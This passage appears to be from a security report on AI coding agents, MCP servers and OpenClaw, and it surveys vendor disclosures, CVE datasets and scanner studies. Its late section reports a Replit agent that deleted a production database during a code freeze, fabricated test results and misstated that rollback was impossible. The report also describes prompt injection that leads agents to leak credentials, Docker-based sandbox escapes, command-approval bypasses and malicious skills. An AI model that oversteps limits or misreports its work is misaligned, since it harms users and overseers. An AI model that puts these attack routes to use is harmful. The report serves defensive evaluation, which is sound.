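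Three vendors each responded differently to Pillar's finding about the background program, Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run software in isolated containers. The sandboxes in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI restricted the agent's own process but not what Docker would do at the agent's request. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Cursor agreed this was a flaw, fixed it and rated it as high severity.

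OpenAI also agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid a bounty, but it classified the report as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. It reasoned that the default sandbox does not have the problem, because Codex's current permission system blocks contact with local programs like Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow it. That distinction is reasonable, because a user who deliberately allows this contact is in a different position from one who believes it is blocked. But Cursor's users also had to turn on network access before the attack would work, and Cursor still published an advisory. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

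Google downgraded the two Antigravity findings because they would be hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. By contrast, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes findings from August 2026 that included a way around Gemini CLI's limits on what it may execute. Google gave that flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present.

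Vendors can also agree that a reported behavior is not a flaw. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all remember that a user has approved a project folder and do not ask again in later sessions. When researchers reported this in February 2026, Anthropic called it "Informative", OpenAI called it informational and Google marked it "Won't Fix", according to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Antunovic concedes that the behavior is by design, and it spares users repeated requests. Still, the problem is similar to the 2025 flaw in Cursor, where an approval stayed valid after the approved item changed, and Cursor treated that as a vulnerability.

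A flaw can receive a CVE number even if the vendor rejects the report. Anthropic closed two reports about Claude Code as "Informative", but the flaws are still listed as CVE-2026-35020 and CVE-2026-35022. Anthropic compared the behavior to a Git feature that runs a helper program the user chooses. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* accepts the comparison but notes that the Git feature has led to seven CVEs since 2020, and that Git's developers added protections after each one.

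A vendor can close a report as "informative" even after fixing the flaw. In another case, Cursor fixed a flaw that let a project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it, then closed the report as informative. The fix took three days, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*.

The security consultancy NCC Group studied Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in a July 2026 paper. According to Hyrax (2026), the paper argues that the products' permissions and sandboxes differ too much for any single assumption about their configuration to hold, and that the line between intended behavior and vulnerability is still disputed. Whether a vendor labels a finding a vulnerability is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do in a given installation. For the Docker finding, an evaluator would learn more by checking whether the agent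 can reach Docker than by checking for a CVE number.

### Three bounties and no advisory

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, who also found one of the gaps in Claude Code's network sandbox, published an attack called "Comment and Control" with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers. It affected three agents that work on GitHub projects automatically: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment on a bug report, and had access to secret credentials and to tools that could reveal them. An outsider could put a prompt injection in that text and get the agent to publish the credentials on GitHub.

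SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties. Anthropic rated the problem critical and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. None of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. A vendor's private severity rating, its bounty and its public disclosure can evidently be only loosely related.

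The fixes were partial. Anthropic blocked one tool that the attack had used but left the review agent with more tools than it needed. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of that change but believes an adapted attack would still work. Google added warnings to the instructions Gemini receives but did not change what the agent can do.

GitHub's Copilot agent already had more protection than the other two. GitHub withheld certain credentials from the agent, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections, but Guan got past all three measures, according to a copy of his post on ThreatCluster. However, the attack on Copilot required a person to assign the hostile bug report to the agent, whereas the other two agents started work automatically.

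GitHub describes the problem as architectural, and Guan's view is similar. He argues that the injected text is not a bug, since "it is context that the agent is designed to process", and that the danger comes from keeping powerful tools and secrets in the same place as untrusted text. No single patched version would remove that danger, so it fits poorly in an advisory that lists affected and fixed versions.

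## The CVE records for MCP software

A few makers produce most coding agents, but anyone can publish an MCP server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 were detectable on the public internet by mid-2026. No vendor's advisory page covers them all, so a survey of their flaws has to start from the CVE list. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) did this for January 2025 to February 2026 and ended up with 24 flaws. The dataset is small enough to check record by record, and parts of it fail that check.

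### From 119 records to 24

The researchers searched the CVE list for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and got 119 records. After they removed duplicates and entries that were withdrawn or only reserved, 108 remained. In 72 of those, "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging or a part of the Linux kernel. Another eight records mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed.

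Of the remaining 24 flaws, 11 were in servers, eight in clients (the applications that connect to servers) and five in software development kits (SDKs), the shared code that developers use to build both. He and colleagues rated 14 of the flaws as critical and seven as high. They attributed 18 to software that did not properly check its input.

The most common vulnerability types were command injection (seven), path traversal (five) and remote code execution (four). These categories overlap because remote code execution is an outcome and command injection is one way to achieve it.

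The researchers also argue that servers mostly have classic input-checking flaws, while clients and SDKs tend to have problems with access, stored passwords or web pages. Their table doesn't support the claim about clients and SDKs. Eight of the 13 client and SDK flaws are command injection or remote code execution, including five of the table's seven command injections. Path traversal is the only common type confined to servers.

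### Command injection

He et al. use CVE-2025-68144 as an example of command injection, in which a system treats outside text as part of a command. The flaw is in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, which lets an agent inspect and change a project's version history.

Two of the server's tools passed a version name to Git without checking it. Git interprets some values as options that change what a command does, and an attacker could use this to overwrite files, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). The fix rejects values that look like options and confirms that Git recognizes the name before the command runs. Pillar Security's finding about supposedly read-only Git commands in Codex involved much the same mistake.

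He and colleagues describe the flaw as letting an attacker run arbitrary commands, but the advisory mentions only overwritten files, and NVD classifies the flaw as argument injection (CWE-88), which is narrower than command injection. An evaluator who relied on the researchers' description would give a red team more power than the advisory supports.

OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) records that the same weakness was found in a different project, git-mcp-server, in September 2026. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* gives it a CVSS 4.0 severity of 8.7, compared with 6.3 for Anthropic's flaw. The lower score is based on the assumption that a user has to be involved and that the damage falls on other systems, while the higher score is based on no user involvement and damage to the server itself.

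### Path traversal

Path traversal lets someone reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. Users could start mcp-server-git with a setting meant to restrict it to one repository, but the server never checked whether later requests stayed inside that repository. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68145*, those requests could reach any other repository the server had access to. The fix follows any links in the configured and requested paths, then refuses the request if it leads outside the configured repository.

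A third flaw in the same server, CVE-2025-68143, is also listed as path traversal. A tool for creating repositories accepted any location on the computer and made it available to the server's other tools. Anthropic removed the tool because the server was only meant for existing repositories. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists 2025.9.25 as the fixed version. If that number reflects the release date, the fix came almost three months before the CVE entry appeared on December 17.

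### DNS rebinding

DNS translates website names into network addresses. Browsers normally stop a web page from reading other sites' data, and they tell sites apart largely by name. In DNS rebinding, the owner of a malicious site changes the address behind its name to that of the visitor's computer. The browser still treats the name as the same site, so the page can communicate with programs running on that computer.

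CVE-2025-66414 affected the MCP SDK for TypeScript, which had its protection against DNS rebinding switched off by default. Developers who built local servers with the SDK could easily assume that only programs on the same computer could reach them. Version 1.24.0 switched the protection on, which fixed the problem in the many projects that share the SDK once their developers updated. An agent already running on the computer would usually not need DNS rebinding, since it can contact local programs directly.

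### Errors in the dataset

One of the 24 records, CVE-2025-68205, has nothing to do with AI. It describes a copying mistake in a Linux sound driver called "nvhdmi-mcp", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail*. He and colleagues designed their filter to remove this kind of record, but they listed the driver as an MCP server with a flaw of type "Other". Their quality check could not have caught the error because the two reviewers looked only at a sample of 30 records that the filter had removed. Without the driver, the dataset has 23 flaws, ten of them in servers.

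The dataset also has gaps. He and colleagues write that their filter kept every known high-severity MCP case from public advisories, but their table omits two critical flaws without explanation. One is CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing servers, which they mention elsewhere in the paper. The other is CVE-2025-6514 in the connection tool mcp-remote, even though their reference list includes an article about it.

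A separate search suggests that many more records exist. For *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched the NVD and GitHub's advisories for 2025 and 2026 and found 63 relevant CVEs in MCP servers. The count excludes clients, SDKs and servers in programming languages that their software could not analyze. Their later cutoff probably explains some of the difference. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, He and colleagues now maintain an extended version of their own dataset.

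The dates are unreliable too. For 20 of the 24 records, the researchers had only the year of disclosure, and their software assigned each of these to January 1. They acknowledge that the resulting peak of 14 records in January 2025 is an artefact. However, they call the seven records in January 2026 a "clear burst", and at least six of those must also have a year-only date.

The exact dates were available. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) shows that the sound-driver entry came out on December 16, 2025, and the three mcp-server-git entries came out the next day. At least four records therefore date from December 2025, but the researchers' chart shows two, so the dataset can't show whether disclosures sped up or slowed down during the period.

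The severity ratings need similar care. He and colleagues rate all three mcp-server-git flaws as critical. Under CVSS 3.1, only the path traversal flaw with the repository setting is critical, at 9.1, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-68145*. The other two are high. The flaw in the repository-creation tool scores 8.8, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-68143*, and Intruder lists the argument injection flaw at 7.1. Under CVSS 4.0, all three are medium, and using the newer scores for these three alone would reduce the number of critical and high flaws from 21 to 18.

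### Studies that scan code

Other researchers have searched the servers for flaws instead of collecting reports. Their results depend heavily on which servers they chose and what they counted as a flaw.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity). It used static analysis, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it. The analysis flagged at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%) and 15,962 weaknesses in total, or about 84 per affected server. The paper doesn't report how many were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted many of the search queries, which the researchers checked for correct syntax and stable behavior but apparently not for false alarms.

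The same study places 66% of the affected servers in the "high" or "very high" risk bands. The bands sound absolute, but they come from a formula that compares servers with one another:

score = 100 × (ln R − ln R_min) / (ln R_max − ln R_min)

R is a server's raw risk, based on the number of findings and on general ratings for each type of weakness. The least risky server in the sample always scores 0 and the riskiest 100, however safe or dangerous the whole group is.

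Sun and colleagues used a stricter standard. Their system, VIPER-MCP, counts a flaw only if it observes a real effect. It first searches the code for places where outside input reaches a sensitive operation, then gives an AI agent a series of prompts designed to make it trigger the flaw. Across 39,884 repositories, it found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by the time of publication. It searched only for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chooses.

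VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, a reported miss rate of 7.7%. But VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. The paper attributes the misses to types of flaw that the system doesn't search for, so all ten were presumably among the other 63 servers. The miss rate for flaws that other people found would then be 16%.

Confirmation also depends on how the agent behaves. In the case studies, the agent often rewrote a hostile value into a harmless one before sending it to the server, so the system had to keep adjusting its prompts. A flaw that fails this test may still be real, and a hostile agent would have no reason to make the value harmless.

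*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent of these studies, bypassed the agent and sent hostile values directly to the tools. It started from the descriptions that tell a model what each tool does and what input it expects. A language model matched the inputs to ready-made security checks, and the system then tried many values on each tool, usually for 60 seconds. It reported a flaw when, for instance, a tool opened a file outside its permitted folder, even if the tool appeared to work normally.

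This method requires servers that run. Of 1,404 repositories with at least one tool, the researchers could install and start 482. Only 273 of those had a tool that worked; in the rest, every tool failed because of a missing password, a missing outside service or another error. The system reported 508 possible flaws in the 273 servers. The researchers rejected 103 after checking by hand and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers.

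| Study | Sample | Confirmation | Leading types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | None reported for 15,962 findings | Missing authorization (30.4%), exposure of sensitive information (15.9%), missing authentication (15.3%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | All 106 reported flaws triggered through an agent | Command injection (34), path traversal (23) and server-side request forgery (8), among 66 listed flaws with CVE numbers |
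| Ananto and colleagues | 273 working servers | About 80% of 508 candidates held up, or 253 flaws without duplicates | Reflected output (115), path traversal (64), log injection (58) |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the flaws that Ananto and colleagues found. In reflected output, a tool repeats hostile input unchanged, which can cause harm if a web page later displays it. In log injection, an outsider's text creates false entries in a log. Both are usually less serious than command injection, although false log entries would matter more if a monitor relied on the log to watch an agent.

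Command injection, the most common type in the CVE dataset, accounts for only three of the 253 flaws. Missing authorization is the most common type in *MCP-in-SoS*, but the CVE dataset has just two flaws of type "unauthorized access". One likely reason is that a local server may not need authorization if it takes requests only from the user's own application. A pattern search would still flag the missing authorization, but nobody would request a CVE number for it.

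### One set of servers, several scanners

Ananto and colleagues also ran other scanners on their 273 servers, so the differences below come from the methods alone.

| Method | Servers flagged | Of these, also flagged by *ToFu* |
|---|---|---|
| *ToFu*, after checks by hand | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reviewing each tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL, a general code scanner | 95 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, code search only | 48 | 36 |
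| VIPER-MCP, confirmed by its agent | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 46 | 23 |

The methods flagged between 4% and 44% of the same servers as flawed. *ToFu* and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number of servers but had only 71 in common. Much of the disagreement is easy to explain. For example, CodeQL raised 59 alerts about a server for Google's office software, but *ToFu* found nothing because only one of the server's tools worked without a Google account.

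In other cases, the methods differ on what counts as a flaw. VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits in four servers that *ToFu* did not flag, and all four involved tools designed to run code or commands. Ananto and colleagues consider this intended behavior. Sun and colleagues say they exclude such tools too, so VIPER-MCP probably flagged these four by mistake. Researchers and the makers of coding agents have similar disputes, but here an automated system has to decide which behavior is intended.

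The choice of sample matters just as much. VIPER-MCP confirmed a flaw in one of every 25 servers in this comparison but found only about one flaw per 376 repositories in its own large scan. Many of those repositories probably contained servers that would not start or needed an outside account, and the system can't confirm a flaw in a server that doesn't run.

Even repeated runs of one scanner give different results. Ananto and colleagues ran *ToFu* three times with the same settings and got between 427 and 436 possible flaws each time, but only 342 appeared in all three runs.

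Some of the servers also caused damage during the tests. One deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path outside the folder it was supposed to use, a third closed terminal sessions that belonged to other programs, and a fourth started new processes without limit. These servers used values they should have checked first. Ananto and colleagues argue that tools should never assume a value is safe because a language model wrote it, and the assumption is even weaker if the model may be hostile.

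### Scan rates and CVE counts

CVE records don't include the total number of servers, so 24 records could come from a few hundred carelessly written servers or from tens of thousands of mostly sound ones. Researchers who scan servers know how many they tested and can calculate a rate, but it counts only the servers where one method detected the kinds of flaws its designers chose to look for.

Padilla tested 414 live servers over the internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable flaws, including SQL injection, where hostile input changes a database query. That sample would not include open-source code that nobody runs or servers that run only on a developer's laptop.

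Scans can also change the CVE counts. Sun and colleagues obtained 67 CVE numbers, almost three times as many as He's dataset contains, and all 67 are for the three types of flaw that their system searches for. If someone repeated the CVE survey today, command injection and path traversal would probably still lead, partly because one team searched for them. The team got CVE numbers for 63% of the flaws it found, compared with 21% of Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's reports about coding agents, so the two sets of CVE counts aren't comparable either.

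Suppose the hospital's agent reads appointment files through an MCP server that should only access one folder. The evaluators must decide whether the red team may read files outside that folder. The mcp-server-git advisory shows that such a restriction has failed in an official server. The 64 path traversal flaws in *ToFu*'s 273 servers suggest that the problem is fairly common in open-source servers that run without special accounts. A server connected to a patient register would almost certainly need an account, so the sample probably excludes such servers.

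## The OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It has more published advisories than any other project on GitHub. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) counted 629 in GitHub's reviewed database on September 23, 2026. The machine-learning library TensorFlow came next with 421.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it OpenClaw on January 29, 2026, and it gained about 60,000 GitHub stars within four days (Li, Shu et al., *ASTELD*, 2026).

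A message to the agent first reaches an adapter for the app it came from, such as Telegram or Slack, which checks whether the sender may use the agent. A central program called the gateway then passes the message to the agent runtime, which assembles the model's input from the message, the earlier conversation, stored memory and any installed skills (add-ons made up mostly of written instructions). If the model's output includes a command to run, the gateway can forward it to a program on the user's machine. That program checks the command against the approval rules and runs it, either in a sandbox or with the user's full access.

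### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified the 470 advisories that appeared between January 31 and April 15, 2026. There were 73 by February 16, another 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 from March to mid-April. The daily average rose from about four to more than twelve, then fell back to about five.

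The researchers sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of the system where an attacker could interfere. They had done the same for 190 advisories in February, so their table shows how the distribution changed.

| Attack surface | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messages from outside apps | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
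| Command approval | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Running the model's tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| The sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| The text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| The user's operating system | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| The connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

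Command approval fell from first place to third, although its count rose from 46 to 77. Messaging channels rose from fourth place to second. Of the 280 advisories added between the two snapshots, 84 concerned messaging channels, 81 the gateway and 31 command approval. An evaluator ranking the risks in February would have started with a different component from one ranking them in April.

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Just 2.3% of the advisories concern the text the model reads, but this is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's exposure to prompt injection to its architecture, which gives the same model both trusted instructions and outside text. Problems of that kind seldom have a patch to announce in an advisory.

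The totals should come from this table, because the paper's detailed sections still use the February counts. For instance, the section on messaging channels discusses 35 advisories rather than the table's 119. The section on tool calls gives 57, which includes the 17 sandbox advisories from February.

### How the search shaped the record

The credits on the first 73 advisories suggest that many people were searching separately, although Suwansathit and colleagues call the advisories a coordinated audit. Fort checked who had reported each one in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. The AI system of Fort's company, AISLE, had found 15, the next most productive reporter had found nine, and reporters outside the top six accounted for 31 credits. AISLE has a commercial interest in the ranking, but the credits are public.

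Most of the 15 flaws AISLE found concerned access control, the checks on who may reach the agent and use its tools. One company's automated system had supplied a fifth of the early record and skewed it toward the kind of flaw it found. The later rise in messaging flaws could have a similar cause. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, each with its own adapter, and someone who has found a mistake in one adapter can easily check the other 14 for it.

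The software was also changing, so some of the shift may be real. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent on each component, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Li and colleagues think the burst of disclosures may reflect researchers' scrutiny as much as any weakness in how the project was run.

The published advisories also depend on which reports the maintainers accepted as valid. OpenClaw says it received 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, published 535, and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports submitted as critical, it says 95 were invalid. Steinberger complains about reports of intended behavior, such as the agent running commands or plugins executing code.

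The project decides such cases with a written trust model, which assumes that each agent serves one trusted person. If an owner shares the agent with strangers, the strangers can use its tools too, and the maintainers do not treat the result as a flaw. This rule is sensible for a personal assistant, but a report closed under it may still accurately describe what the agent can do. An evaluator whose agent serves a whole department cannot rely on the project's assumption.

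On March 10, 2026, a search of only the CVE list would have missed most of OpenClaw's advisories. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the project's page listed 255 advisories that day. VulnCheck had asked to handle CVE numbers for 170 advisories that had none. One maintainer replied that GitHub advisories were enough for now, and MITRE objected to VulnCheck claiming so many at once.

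Even the busiest period depends on the source. The public tracker that Li and colleagues use peaked in March, with nine new entries in four days. GitHub advisories peaked in late February, at more than twelve a day. Neither source covers users' complaints on Reddit and in GitHub issues, which *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines.

In a later audit with a clearer scope, the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw with help from OpenAI's Codex, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. Recurring causes included several internal names for the same thing and differences between what the software checked and what it then did. Both resemble mistakes that Suwansathit and colleagues had found in the spring.

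### Access rules that relied on changeable names

An OpenClaw user can restrict the agent to an allowlist of senders. Messaging platforms typically give each account a permanent identifier and let its owner choose a visible name. In 13 of the 35 messaging advisories from February, the adapter accepted the visible name as proof of identity, even though someone else could use the same name.

OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's optional plugin for Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat program. The plugin checked display names against its allowlist, so any user of the chat server could pass the check by adopting a name on the list. The flaw affected only people who had installed the plugin, and version 2026.2.6 fixed it by comparing only permanent identifiers.

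The Telegram adapter accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can later claim, so an approval could pass to a stranger without anyone attacking the system. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 6.9, while the Nextcloud flaw scored 9.3. Under CVSS 4.0, both flaws have the same ratings for attack difficulty. The scorers differed only on how much harm an unauthorised sender could do, which depends mostly on what the agent can access.

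Ordinary testing had not caught the Telegram mistake because the developers had intended the adapter to accept approved usernames, and one of the project's tests confirmed that it did. After the fix, the same test confirms that the adapter rejects them. The developers also had to write a repair tool that replaces saved usernames with permanent numbers, since the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate users.

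Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to OpenClaw's developers writing each adapter separately, with no shared code for identifying senders. The researchers argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws. It would also have been easier to audit, but if it had contained the same mistake, it would have exposed every platform at once, much as an unsafe default in the MCP SDK for TypeScript exposed many servers.

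The other 22 messaging advisories also involve misplaced trust. Ten concern adapters that did not properly verify that an automated notice came from the claimed platform. In one of these, the developers had documented the weaker setting as "less secure". The remaining 12 concern adapters that leaked credentials or passed outside content to the agent.

OpenClaw made a related mistake with messages between agent sessions. One session can send instructions to another, and the receiving session stored them as if the user had written them. An outsider who had influenced one agent could therefore direct others. The fix labels each message with its source. A multi-agent evaluation would need to check for this mistake, although only one OpenClaw advisory concerns messages between agents.

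### Command rules that only read the text

Like the command checks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, OpenClaw's approval component relies on the assumption that a command's text shows what the command will do. Suwansathit and colleagues traced three flaws to this assumption. The project patched the flaws separately between February 22 and 24.

In one case, the check interpreted a line break differently from the command shell. In another, the user's approval of a program that bundles many smaller tools extended to tools the user had not approved. In the third, the program accepted a blocked option under a shortened name. The fixes made the check reject ambiguous line breaks, identify the tool inside the bundle and expand shortened options before comparing them with the rules.

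These repairs leave the method unchanged, and it failed again. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (July 2, 2026) describes a check that approved a command before the shell expanded part of its text into something else. The flaw affected only certain installations with automatic approval. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest a more thorough fix that starts approved programs directly, without a shell to reinterpret the text.

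The researchers attribute a large family of flaws to this one cause, but they analyze only three in detail. The April total for command approval is 77 advisories, some of which may have other causes.

How much the check matters depends on how people use it. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that found most OpenClaw users choose to approve all actions of a given type automatically. On those users' machines, an agent often wouldn't need to exploit a flaw to run a command without approval. A red team that had to get each action past a careful user would face tighter limits than many real agents do.

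### Limits that the agent's own requests could change

Two of the OpenClaw advisories are serious mainly in combination. A tool available to the agent could be told which gateway to connect to, and OpenClaw didn't check that the gateway was legitimate. Connecting to the wrong one would reveal a credential. The gateway also let anyone entitled to run commands change the rules for approving them. Together, these flaws meant that a model's tool call could lead to unrestricted commands on the user's computer.

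The fixes limit the agent to configured gateways and remove changes to approval rules from the requests the gateway forwards. The paper refers to three advisories, but its references list two, which cover three changes to the code. Severity scores apply to individual flaws, and each of these was rated moderate or high, so an evaluator who discarded everything below critical would miss this path.

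The hospital's evaluators wanted to know whether an agent could change its own permission settings, and this is a closer precedent than Cursor's approval flaw. The paper still assumes an outsider who manipulates the agent. A later advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), deals more directly with the agent itself. It concerns a faulty guard on changes to saved settings. Only the owner could reach the affected function, but the maintainers kept the rating at high because their security model does not treat the AI model as trusted.

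The developers made a similar assumption about the sandbox, that its settings came only from the person running the system. OpenClaw passed those settings to Docker, the program that provides the isolation, without checking them. But a malicious plugin or an agent session with access to the configuration could change them and expose the rest of the machine.

To correct this, the developers added 691 lines of code and removed six. The new code rejects unsafe network and security settings and blocks a list of sensitive locations. Suwansathit and colleagues infer from the size of the change that OpenClaw had been relying on Docker's defaults for protection. The fix still depends on a list of forbidden items being complete. Pillar Security found the same weakness in Antigravity's sandbox.

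### A skill that delivered malware

In February 2026, a user reported a malicious skill on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. The skill was advertised as a source of financial data but provided none. Its instructions listed a piece of malware as a required program, so the agent would tell the user to install it.

OpenClaw put a skill's text into the model's input with the same standing as the owner's instructions. This was safe only if every installed skill reflected what the owner wanted. The software also did not check a skill's contents against a trusted copy. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the marketplace review and sign skills, and that third-party text be labeled in the model's input.

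The paper's abstract describes the attack as happening entirely within the text the model was reading, but its detailed account shows that the user also had to run the program. The case is therefore good evidence that a skill can use an agent to persuade a user, and weaker evidence about what an agent would do on its own. It is also not among the 470 advisories, because it was reported as an ordinary GitHub issue. The skill exploited the marketplace's openness and didn't need a bug in OpenClaw's code.

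Li and colleagues report that the company Koi Security first identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and that the known total later reached 1,184. The marketplace grew considerably in the meantime, so the later figure does not give a rate. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that more malicious skills were found in June, including two programs that steal data from Macs.

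Automated screening has produced many false alarms. OpenClaw's maintainers closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, and around 460 of them were appeals by authors whose skills the screening had wrongly flagged.

### Advisories as a test set

Researchers can also use a large collection of advisories to test whether tools detect known flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, built such a test, called OpenClawBench, from the 602 advisories published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They needed the code as it stood just before each fix. They could not recover the fix for 130 advisories, and another 26 involved no code that their tools could scan, which left 446. An appendix gives 365 as the number of advisories with a link to a fix, which does not fit these figures.

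The researchers divided the 446 advisories by publication date. They read the 229 from before April 1 and wrote rules for recognizing similar code. One rule flags code that builds a file path from outside input if the same function never checks where the path leads. The rule set, ClawAudit, extends two existing scanners, with 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. The researchers collected the 217 later advisories only after finishing the rules, and they ran the test on them once.

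The main measure is recall, the share of known flaws that a scanner detects.

| Scanner | Recall on the 229 earlier advisories | Recall on the 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep alone | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL alone | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The standard rules performed poorly because they were written mainly for ordinary web applications. Semgrep alone detected none of the 15 flaws in which a program follows a link to a place it should not reach, but with ClawAudit it detected 13. The same mistake also occurred in Claude Code and Cursor.

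However, the recall figures are generous, because a scanner gets credit for an advisory if it flags anything in a file that the fix changed, even if the flagged line has nothing to do with the flaw. Rules that raise many alerts will get some credit by chance. The benchmark contains no comparable safe code, so it can't be used to measure how often this happens.

In a trial on OpenClaw's complete code from June 2026, ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three in each sample to be correct, a precision of 12%. "Correct" meant only that the code matched the rule's pattern, so even these six findings may not be exploitable. The samples were spread across the rules, and the rules with the most findings had no correct ones among those checked, so the precision across all 7,229 findings could well be lower.

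When the flaws are split by date, the rules' recall changes by less than four percentage points from the earlier ones to the later ones. It should have dropped sharply if the rules had only matched details specific to the earlier flaws. The small change suggests that OpenClaw's developers kept making similar mistakes, or at least that researchers kept finding similar ones.

The split does not show that the rules would work on other agents. Both halves come from one project, with the same developers, the same coding habits and often the same function names, and Zhang and colleagues tested no other framework. Splitting by publication date is also imperfect, because a flaw published in April may be as old as one published in February. The later half contains only disclosed flaws, so it cannot be used to measure recall on unreported ones.

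Recall also varied by type of flaw. For command injection, CodeQL with ClawAudit detected 90% of the 20 earlier advisories but only 60% of the ten later ones, because two of its rules described the mistake too narrowly to cover the forms it took in the later flaws. Incomplete lists of forbidden items were even harder to detect, with at most half found across both periods, because code with an entry missing from such a list looks exactly like correct code.

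## User bug reports about what coding agents did

Most of the advisories for coding agents, MCP servers and OpenClaw describe an outsider who takes control of an agent or gets past its limits. Users' bug reports are closer to a control evaluation in one respect, because they describe agents that crossed limits during ordinary work, without an attacker.

In July 2025, an agent on the programming service Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It also fabricated test results and wrongly said the deletion could not be rolled back, according to the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants*. The agent seems to have used access it already had, so there was no flaw of the usual kind to describe in an advisory.

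User bug reports usually start with actual damage, rather than the possible damage that most advisories describe. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of events involving AI agents. Two of the 199 records that came from responsible disclosure of a flaw document real harm, compared with 87 of the 92 records of failures with no attacker. This gap mostly reflects why people file reports, so it can't be used to compare the danger of disclosed flaws with that of failures without an attacker.

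### From 16,586 issues to 547 failures

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are users' public bug reports and change requests, from 13 repositories for coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three open-weight language models classified each issue, and their majority vote reduced the set to 789 candidates. The first author and two annotators then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests framed as safety concerns, and bugs with no operational impact, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

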